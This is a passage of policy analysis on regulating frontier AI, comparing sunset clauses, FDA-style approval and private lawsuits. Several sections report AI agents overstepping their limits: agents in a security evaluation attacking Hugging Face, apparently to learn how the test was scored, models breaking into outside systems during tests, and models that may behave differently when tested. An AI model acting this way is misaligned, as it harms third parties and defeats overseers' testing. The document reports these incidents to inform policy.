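A milder remedy is to review a rule regularly without letting it expire. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study covered hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies, and in 90 percent of them the agency revised, clarified or removed some of the text. Frazier infers that legislators probably get many laws wrong too. But clarifying a sentence is a small change, so the figure doesn't show that nine in ten rules were mistaken.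 It suggests that reviews can lead to changes when officials take them seriously.

A sunset clause also makes refusal the default, because the law expires unless the legislature renews it. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president would each independently renew a good AI safety law with a probability of 90 percent. The law would have a 73 percent chance of surviving its first renewal and only a 39 percent chance of surviving three. A minority too small to repeal the law could still end it by preventing a vote on renewal. Sunset clauses are therefore an awkward remedy for anyone who thinks American government has too many veto points, because every renewal sends the law through all of them again. If the clause applied to an agency's regulations, the agency might have to go through public comment, White House review and lawsuits again each time.

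The details of a law, such as the amount of computing power that brings a model under the rules, are the parts most likely to go out of date. Congress could let that threshold expire every two years and have the regulator set a new one by a short procedure, while the regulator's basic authority remained in place. Emergency orders against a single model are also good candidates for expiry dates. If an official had to renew such an order every 90 days with new evidence, it couldn't keep a model off the market just because no one had reviewed it.

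## What does drug approval teach about testing AI before release?

No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Economists have measured the effects of this system for half a century, so the evidence on the harm caused by waiting for permission is firmer here than in most industries. Officials and scientists who want to license AI also tend to cite the FDA as a model.

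### Two ways to be wrong

A drug reviewer can approve a harmful or useless drug, which statisticians call a Type I error. The reviewer can also reject a good drug or take too long to approve it, which is a Type II error. With a fixed amount of evidence, guarding against one error makes the other more likely.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, written by critics of the agency, explains why officials fear approving a bad drug more than holding back a good one. When an approved drug cripples a child, reporters can find the child, the parents and the officials responsible. When a child dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, the parents probably never learn that the drug existed. People also notice bad drugs, and doctors stop prescribing them, but there is no similar way to notice that a good drug is missing.

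Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Pandolfi reports in *The Invisible Graveyard* that Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the agency, said he couldn't find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug. AIDS was a partial exception, because the patients organized and protested.

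The phrase "invisible graveyard" comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok (not Maxwell Tabarrok, the critic of AI regulation). In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), he argues that the lopsided blame makes officials too cautious, and that people die uncounted while waiting for good drugs. The agency therefore faces little pressure to change. Pandolfi repeats an estimate that about 30,000 people died because the United States approved beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, three years after Britain did.

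The account of officials' incentives is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how large the graveyard is. The people who are alive or healthy because a bad drug never reached them also go uncounted. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer in her first month on the job, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. Javorsky recounts in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that the company pressed her for approval and that colleagues joined in calling her unreasonable. Under the law of the time, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, and Kelsey repeatedly stopped the clock by asking for more data. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, affecting at least 10,000 children worldwide.

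Defenders of the FDA add that the graveyard argument depends on knowing which drugs are good, and we know this largely because companies had to run trials. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stresses that companies produce this evidence because they can't enter the market without it. If companies could sell first and test later, patients would get some good drugs sooner but would have more trouble telling them from the useless ones.

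### What the 1962 amendments did

The thalidomide scandal led Congress to tighten the law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve each application. Previously, an application took effect automatically if the FDA didn't act before a deadline.

In 1973, the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of the 1962 amendments. He used figures from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law, and compared that with how many they did introduce. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a substance not previously marketed) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he concluded that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug without making ineffective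 drugs less common. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in avoidable sickness and death.

The number of new drugs clearly fell, but the cause is harder to establish. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made them and their customers more careful under any law. Economists who later used Britain as a comparison still attributed part of the decline to the amendments. Peltzman's finding about ineffective drugs is more open to challenge, because he judged a drug's worth by whether people kept buying it. Reason predicted at the time that the FDA's defenders would attack this assumption, and they had good grounds to, because many patients recover without treatment and credit whatever they took.

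Kelsey stopped thalidomide under the pre-1962 law, which required proof only of safety. The 1962 law added proof of effectiveness and ended automatic approval, and Peltzman measured the cost of those changes. Nobody in Congress proposes requiring developers to prove that their chatbots are useful, so his figures are a poor guide to the cost of a test of safety alone. They are more useful as a warning about what happens when legislators respond to a near miss by expanding a law that has just worked.

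### How strict should the test be?

The usual standard in drug trials allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that does nothing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked what chance would do the least harm overall for each disease.

They gave each mistake a cost per patient. Approving an ineffective drug with side effects costs *c*₁, which they set at 0.07 from national figures on the harm done by medical treatment, on a scale where death is 1. Rejecting an effective drug costs *c*₂, the severity of the disease, which they calculated from deaths and years lived with disability. They assumed that half of all drugs entering a trial work. Leaving aside harm during the trial itself, the expected cost per patient is

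½*c*₁ × (chance of approving a useless drug) + ½*c*₂ × (chance of rejecting a good one).

For a trial of a given size, this cost is lowest when the approval cutoff is

*z* = *d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*d*,

where *d* is the number of standard errors by which a drug that works would, on average, raise the trial's result. The conventional cutoff is 1.96. As the disease gets worse, *c*₂ rises and the cutoff falls. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, about ten times the cost of side effects, and the best cutoff is only about 0.6.

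| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat found the usual standard for drug approval too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases they examined and too lax for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer. In the final version of their paper, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), they calculate that the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

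Tabarrok welcomed the 2015 version as support for his view, and it does support it for deadly diseases. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the candidate drugs work. If only one in ten did, the best error rate for pancreatic cancer in a trial of the same size would fall from about 28 percent to about 8 percent. A looser standard would also give companies a reason to submit more useless drugs, since each would have a one-in-four chance of approval.

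The general lesson holds despite these doubts. A single standard for every product will be too strict for some and too lax for others, and an argument about whether a regulator is "too cautious" can't be settled until someone specifies how much harm each kind of mistake does. National health statistics provide rough figures for medicines, but nobody has comparable figures for frontier AI, and estimates of the worst loss vary so widely that the choice of estimate would determine the answer.

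### Fees, deadlines and an emergency

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide. If it missed a target, the drug still could not be sold until the agency approved it.

The median approval time for standard drug applications fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 3.1 percent in the eight years before user fees began and 3.5 percent in the eight years after, though the comparison looks better or worse depending on the years chosen. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis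 of the FDA* (2008) that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the years of life lost to drugs that companies later withdrew was 56,000.

But deadlines may also have weakened safety reviews. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before its deadline, and that these drugs were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. Difficult cases take longer, which could explain part of the pattern, but reviewers close to a deadline may also settle for less evidence. An AI office with 90 days to decide should expect to make many of its decisions just before the deadline, which strengthens the case for letting it extend a review when reviewers find something alarming.

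The Covid-19 vaccines showed how fast the FDA could move when delay had visible victims. Pfizer and BioNTech asked for emergency authorization on 20 November 2020 and received it three weeks later, on 11 December. The evidence was still strong. In a trial of more than 43,000 people, 162 of the 170 who fell ill with Covid had received the placebo. The agency had insisted on a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose. Britain authorized the same vaccine on 2 December, and since thousands of Americans were dying every day, critics could fairly ask what the FDA had achieved by taking nine days longer.

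The economist Casey Mulligan, who revisited earlier Chicago research in *Peltzman Revisited*, concluded that the accelerated vaccine approval had unprecedented net benefits. He also pointed out that people without a vaccine closed schools and cancelled medical appointments, and that no regulator had tested whether those substitutes were safe or effective. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) calls this point rarely considered.

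The same question applies to a delayed AI model. Many users would stay with the previous model, which is a tolerable substitute with a known record. Others might switch to a foreign model that no American official has examined, and the delay could then make them less safe.

### Where models differ from medicines

Most of the harm from a bad drug falls on the patient who takes it. A patient dying of pancreatic cancer may reasonably accept a one-in-four chance that a new drug is useless, and the case for a looser standard depends on respecting that choice. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims may never have used it or agreed to the risk. They are more like people who live downstream of a chemical plant. The comparison with medicine fits better for harms that fall on the user, such as those from bad financial advice, and the case for letting people choose is stronger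 there.

The FDA approves a drug for a particular purpose. A trial tests whether tumours shrink or patients live longer, and the company knows beforehand what would count as success. A frontier model has no single purpose, so nearly everything people do with it resembles "off-label" use, in which doctors prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. A regulator can still test for a few specific dangers, such as serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. A pass would then mean only that the model seemed safe in those respects, and the public would need to understand that.

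Even a good trial misses rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a given side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. Similarly, if an AI developer runs three million test conversations without a dangerous failure, the true rate could still be one in a million, which would mean ten failures a day for a service with ten million daily conversations. The rate would be higher in conversations with people trying to defeat the safeguards. Unlike a patient's body, a model may also behave differently in a trial, because it can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Javorsky concludes that AI developers should have to keep reporting problems after release, as drug companies do. This seems right, although a report can't undo a leak or an attack.

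An approved drug remains the same molecule, but developers revise AI models constantly and can give even an unchanged model new tools that greatly extend what it can do. If every revision needed fresh approval, the regulator could not keep up, but if none did, the original approval would soon mean little. The FDA already faces a small version of this problem, since it has cleared hundreds of medical devices that use AI. It lets manufacturers submit a plan of expected changes and then make them without a new application. An AI regulator could do the same for routine updates and require new tests when a revision substantially increases a dangerous ability.

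Delays to AI models might also be easier to notice than delays to drugs. Developers know which model officials are holding up, and they have the money to complain about it. When the June export-control order took Anthropic's models offline, customers noticed at once. But nobody can see the discoveries that a delayed model would have helped people make. From the New World predicts that slowing AI research would kill hundreds of thousands of Americans or more, but gives no calculation. A promising drug suggested by a model would still need years of trials, so delaying the model by three months need not delay the drug by three months.

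### An FDA for AI

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for AI companies to satisfy a regulator before releasing a product (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). According to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he noted that a drug company has to do around a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and thought AI should face at least that sort of requirement. He guessed that matters might get much worse within a year or two.

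Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. She wants AI developers to carry the burden of proof and a regulator to have the authority to audit them. She argues that mandatory testing stopped careless drug companies from outcompeting careful ones, and that this is partly why American biotechnology came to lead the world.

She also acknowledges the drawbacks of drug approval. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, which she blames partly on regulators' falling tolerance for risk. She says the expense of approval prices out small companies, as training costs already do in frontier AI.

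*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, lists several measures that governments should seriously pursue before applying an approval regime to these models. This caution makes sense, because a licensing office without good tests would have little to base a refusal on except suspicion.

The idea briefly reached the White House when Kevin Hassett suggested it, but technology companies and other officials pushed back (CSIS, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). The June order provides for voluntary vetting that can last up to a month before release (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks denied that this amounted to an FDA for AI and pointed out that the order forbids any new licensing requirement (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026).

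A July commentary from the Cato Institute argues that the government had created an approval process for AI that was worse than the FDA's. Cato has criticized the FDA since the 1970s, and the commentary opposes FDA-style approval for a technology that changes so fast. But it concedes that the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, whereas nobody outside the government knew what had made Anthropic's Fable too dangerous in June or safe enough a few weeks later.

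Other critics want to move the decision away from politicians. Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (September 2026) calls for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* considers a body like FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Either arrangement would reduce the risk of political favouritism. But a body that the industry pays for has reasons to avoid refusing a model, so it might make more Type I errors (approving harmful models), whereas the FDA makes Type II errors (keeping out good drugs).

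Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI does not need such drastic control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They warn that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do great damage if AI turned out to be ordinary. Their advice on resilience is sound on almost any view of the risk, but their case against requiring approval before release depends on the slow pace they predict. AI developments since they wrote in April 2025 make that pace harder to count on.

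### Why an FDA critic backs AI rules

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is a fierce critic of the FDA. In a 2021 post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The FDA Is Still Much Too Strict* (2021), he wrote that the agency's failures over Covid were typical of everything it does, and that the public never hears about its other failures because they involve rare diseases. Yet in 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk that was vetoed, and published its supporters' account of the fight on his blog.

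Alexander's stated reason, given at Astral Codex Ten, comes from the mathematics of gambling. Suppose a bet at even odds wins 60 percent of the time. Someone who stakes everything on it ten times in a row will end up, on average, with about six times the starting money. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6 percent chance of winning all ten bets, and otherwise the gambler loses everything. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow over a long series of bets, the gambler would stake only 20 percent of their current money each time. Alexander argues that medicines, nuclear power and most other inventions are good bets that a civilization can survive losing now and then. He regards a technology that could destroy the world as a bet that stakes everything.

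Alexander's readers raised two good objections. The first is that AI research consists of thousands of separate projects, so society can place small bets and raise them if they go well. But small bets help only while each loss is survivable and someone checks the result before raising the stake, which is roughly the purpose of testing before release. The second is that opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s also believed they were preventing a catastrophe. This is harder to answer, and it means his exception for AI is only as strong as the evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify it.

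Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* applies the invisible graveyard argument to AI laws. Like the free-market writers, it warns that mild rules can grow stricter, and it notes that Alexander acknowledges this tendency. The 1962 amendments support this concern.

### Harm before release

Requiring approval at release does not prevent harm that happens earlier, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 by OpenAI agents that were taking part in a security evaluation. METR (2026), an independent group that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

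Anthropic (2026) described four similar incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, after a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted the evidence that they weren't. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned.

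Requiring a licence for release would have prevented none of this, and a law that required more testing without rules on containment could have caused more of it. The comparison with medicine is more useful here than most of its advocates notice, because the FDA also controls when testing on people can begin. Before a company gives an experimental drug to people, it must send the agency its laboratory results and its plan for the trial. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the trial may begin. The first trials usually involve fewer than a hundred people, and later trials include more as the evidence improves.

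Several AI proposals would intervene at a similar point, including the SAFE AI Act, which would require tests before internal use. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would put independent examiners inside AI companies while the work is under way. It cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing inspectors in its contractors' factories instead of waiting for a weapon to misfire. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally sceptical of new regulation, but he finds it more practical to require an evaluation before a lab uses an internal model to build its successor than to ban self-improving AI. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had met them.

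Those questions are hard to answer about a model but easier to answer about the place where a company tests it. An inspector can check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet without determining what the model might do if it got out, and one inspection could cover many models. A short containment review that let the company proceed if officials didn't respond would add little delay and would address the failure that Anthropic described.

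## Should private lawsuits enforce AI safety laws?

Enforcing a safety rule in the United States usually requires someone who can sue. Legislators can let only public officials sue, or they can add a private right of action, which lets private people sue as well. Abundance writers distrust private enforcement because private lawsuits have held up so much housing and infrastructure. Their objection is much stronger against lawsuits that stop a project before it starts than against lawsuits that make a company pay for harm it has already done.

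### Adversarial legalism

Robert Kagan, the source of Francis Fukuyama's account of the Port of Oakland, coined the phrase "adversarial legalism". In his 2001 book of that name, he uses it to mean the American habit of making and carrying out policy through lawsuits, in which the parties' lawyers do most of the work that civil servants do elsewhere. He finds the system unusually expensive and unpredictable, but also unusually open to people whom officials ignore. Black families used it against segregated schools, and prisoners used it against brutal conditions.

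In *Abundance*, Klein and Thompson draw on the historian Paul Sabin's *Public Citizens* (2021), which describes how Ralph Nader and other liberal lawyers of the 1960s and 1970s sued agencies they thought had grown too close to industry. The lawsuits stopped some destructive projects, but anyone with a complaint and a lawyer could then use the same laws. Two neighbourhood groups sued over student housing in Berkeley, and in February 2023 a California appeals court held it up, partly because the university had not studied how much noise the students might make. The legislature changed the law that September, and the university won in the state's supreme court in June 2024.

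The best figures concern lawsuits under NEPA, the federal environmental review law. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, covers 387 NEPA cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them. On average, a case ended 4.2 years after the environmental review was published. Advocacy groups brought 72 percent of the challenges, and ten organizations brought about a third of those challenges.

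Cases that reach an appeals court are the slowest, so the average overstates how long a typical lawsuit takes, and construction sometimes continues in the meantime. Lawsuits are also rare, with about one for every 450 decisions under the law, according to Ruple and Race in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020). But the risk is much higher for the projects that abundance writers care about most. In *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2023), Bennon and Wilson found that opponents challenged 28 percent of 355 such projects in court, including nearly two thirds of the solar ones.

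An opponent who expects to lose can still gain from suing. Suppose a lawsuit lasts three years and each year of delay costs the developer $40 million. The developer would save money by paying the opponent less than $120 million to drop the case, even if it were certain to win. The permitting act of December 2026 should weaken this threat, since it lets a project proceed while the agency corrects its review.

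Delays from lawsuits would hurt an AI developer more than a railway. If a rival or an advocacy group could challenge a company's safety tests in court and keep a model off the market during the case, the model would be obsolete before the court ruled. No frontier AI law now in force gives private parties that power.

### Lawsuits after the harm

In a lawsuit for damages, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant caused an injury, and the usual remedy is money. A company doesn't need a court's permission to release a model. It estimates what it may have to pay and releases the model if it still expects to profit.

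Some of these cases are already under way without any special AI law. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued the company in August 2025, and it introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about a month later. Journalists and legislators were also pressing the company, so the change can't be credited to the lawsuit alone. Still, the product improved without anyone having to approve it first.

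In practice, private lawsuits can act more like vetoes. A company that fears ruinous damages may withhold a useful model, and the public loses it just as it would if an official had refused. Judges can also order a company to stop an activity, not only to pay damages. But a company that faces only damages weighs the benefits of release against the harm, whereas a neighbour who sues to stop an apartment building has no reason to care about its future tenants.

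### When is liability enough?

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability tends to work better if companies know more about the risks than regulators do, because they can choose the cheapest precautions themselves. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to check everyone. Regulation is better if companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, or if they would often escape a lawsuit because the harm is widely spread, appears late or is hard to trace.

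Frontier AI has all of these features. Developers understand their models better than any official does, which favours liability. But if a terrorist built a weapon with a model's help, the victims would have trouble proving that he couldn't have built it without the model, and even more trouble collecting damages.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion could take a precaution that would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so it will never spend more than $500 million a year on this precaution, however bad the disaster.

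| Damage if the disaster happens | Most the precaution is worth to the public, per year | Most the company would pay for it, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $500 million |

Liability leads the company to the right decision in the first two rows. In the last row, a precaution costing $2 billion a year would be well worth it for the public, but the company would refuse to pay for it. A richer company would make the right decision over a wider range, but still only up to a limit, and an uninsured start-up's limit would be very low.

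In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests a way to account for damages too large for a company to pay. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. If a trillion-dollar disaster would leave $900 billion unpaid, and a company could expect a hundred near misses for every disaster, an extra $9 billion for each near miss would cover the unpaid amount.

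This is clever, but nobody knows the ratio of near misses to disasters. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages will be constitutional. If an AI agent's escape did $5 million of damage, a court could probably add at most about $45 million in punitive damages. Weil acknowledges the difficulty and suggests that legislators could change the law. As things stand, liability is a good way to govern ordinary AI accidents but not catastrophes. Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together, with regulation setting a minimum and liability encouraging companies to do more.

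### Who can sue under the AI laws?

American legislators have mostly divided enforcement this way. Officials enforce the laws about catastrophes, while private people can sue mainly over injuries to individuals.

| Law or bill | Who can sue to enforce it | What they can seek |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Attorney general | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30%; damages; court orders |
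| SB 53 (California) | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 243, on companion chatbots (California) | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; court orders; lawyers' fees |
| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | Federal and state attorneys general, individuals, groups of victims | Damages; court orders |
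| SAFE AI Act (federal draft) | Officials; possibly victims | Civil penalties; liability to third parties |

SB 1047's opponents often attacked it as a liability bill. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, an essay from From the New World, quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison with electric motors. Ng argues that if manufacturers were liable whenever someone put their motors in a bomb, they would stop making useful motors, and the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines. The essay proposes that Congress override state laws and shield developers from liability for what users do, as it shields websites for what users post.

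Ng's comparison to a motor is a fair argument against holding developers liable for every misuse. It is less fair to the final version of SB 1047, under which the attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken a duty in the law. The legislature had also removed most penalties for violations that had neither caused harm nor created an imminent threat. The comparison also doesn't fit cases where there is no user to blame, as when OpenAI's agents effectively decided by themselves to break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

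Maximum penalties vary widely. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have authorized penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, so a three-month violation could cost about $90 million.

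California's companion-chatbot law, which requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, has the smallest stated penalty. But if 100,000 users could each show an injury from one violation, together they could claim at least $100 million.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over a defective design or a failure to warn. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, from October 2026, targets AI agents more directly. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents harm them.

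The SAFE AI Act's liability rule, which Hashim and colleagues call ambitious, would also cover a third party like Hugging Face. The November announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs does not specify who could bring such a claim. If only the Commerce Department could, the rule would do little for a victim under an administration friendly to the developer.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft, discussed by Senate negotiators, that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies while overriding state AI laws. Victims of negligence normally rely on such a duty when they sue, but Congress can create one that only officials can enforce. If a federal law did that and also overrode state laws, victims might have fewer rights than they have now.

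Several laws also let employees sue, though only to protect themselves. Under SB 53, employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger, and can recover their lawyers' fees if they win. SB 1047 would have protected a wider group of workers. New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's general labour law, which also allows employees to sue over retaliation. None of these lawsuits can delay a release, but they help enforce the laws by protecting the employees who notice a violation first, who often have the most to lose by reporting it.

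### California v. OpenAI

The first big American lawsuit over an AI developer's loss of control came from a public official. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, less than four months after OpenAI announced the attack. He had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

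Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and heavily edited documents.

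OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major lab has found. It says it has published technical and independent reports, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The claim about other labs is largely true, as Anthropic, Meta and Google have all confirmed similar break-ins. This is a weak defence against the charge of carelessness, but it shows a weakness of governing by lawsuit, because a court order would bind only OpenAI, whereas a containment rule would also bind its competitors.

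The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the conduct and pay back money that others lost. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant responsible. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a million users whom OpenAI had misled about its safety, it would be $2.5 billion. The companies that built these models could not have known beforehand how a judge would count violations, a kind of unpredictability Kagan would recognize.

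The case may also take a long time. Californian counties and cities used the nuisance law against lead paint manufacturers in a case that began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. Even if the OpenAI case moved ten times as fast, the judge would be ruling on testing methods that the company had probably abandoned. But models can be released before the verdict, so a slow case would delay only the remedy.

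### Idle officials and eager lawyers

The main argument for private lawsuits is that officials may do nothing. An agency can run short of money, grow close to the industry or answer to a president who prefers voluntary agreements. Illinois and Texas, for example, both restrict companies from collecting fingerprints and face scans without consent. Illinois lets the people affected sue for $1,000 or more per violation. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, and although the law dates from 2009, no attorney general used it until 2022.

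By then Facebook had agreed to pay its Illinois users $650 million. But when Texas did sue, it got $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company, Meta. A determined official can achieve more than private lawyers, though residents may have to wait thirteen years for one to sue.

Illinois also shows that awarding a fixed sum for each violation, without proof of loss, can produce a penalty far out of proportion to the harm. Lawyers sued thousands of employers, many of them over fingerprint clocks that workers used to record their hours. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation, and the hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it might owe its workers more than $17 billion. The next year, the legislature limited the law to one award per person.

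Small firms are the most exposed to private lawsuits because they can't afford to defend themselves in court. California's Unfair Competition Law once let anyone sue on the public's behalf, even if they had lost nothing themselves. In the early 2000s, a firm called the Trevor Law Group used it to sue large numbers of garages and restaurants, often over trivial violations, and offered to drop each case for a few thousand dollars. An owner who expected to spend $20,000 on a defence would save money by settling for $5,000, even if they had done nothing wrong. Voters ended this in 2004 by limiting private lawsuits under the law to people who had lost money or property.

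Settlements can also hide dangers from other users that a safety law is supposed to reveal, because a company may pay a victim on condition that the documents stay secret. Even successful litigation wastes a lot of money. The RAND Corporation's *Asbestos Litigation* (2005) estimates that businesses and insurers spent $70 billion on asbestos claims up to 2002, and that claimants received only about 42 cents of each dollar.

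These problems are a good reason to bar private lawsuits over a late report or a badly written safety plan, where there is no victim to compensate, but a weaker reason to bar claims from anyone an AI agent has harmed. Hugging Face could prove its losses, so it would not need a fixed sum per violation. A start-up that never loses control of an agent would have little to fear from such a claim.

Congress has also partly addressed official inaction by letting private people sue polluters for violating the Clean Air Act of 1970. They usually have to give the government 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if it is already pursuing the case in court. Any penalties go to the public treasury. An AI law could copy this for serious violations, such as testing a dangerous model without the required containment, while reserving for officials any power to stop a release. Advocacy groups could still recover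 their lawyers' fees, so some would sue too eagerly, but an attorney general who disliked a case could take it over.

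## Do AI bills try to do too many things at once?

A government can slow down its own project by asking too much of it, even where no neighbour can sue. In *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism*, Klein (2023) argues that Democrats often add worthwhile goals to a project until it becomes slow and expensive, or fails at its main purpose. He compares these goals to the toppings on an everything bagel, which is good because the baker adds enough and then stops. Several AI bills deal with children, jobs and copyright as well as catastrophes, so they seem open to the same criticism.

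### Homes and chip factories

Klein visited Tahanan, a San Francisco building with 145 studio flats for chronically homeless people. It was built in three years for less than $400,000 a flat. Affordable housing in the city typically takes six years or more and costs $600,000 to $700,000 a flat, so at the usual price the building would have cost at least $29 million more. A state law sped up the zoning decision, but the developers succeeded mainly because a $50 million private grant from Charles and Helen Schwab let them avoid the rules that come with public money.

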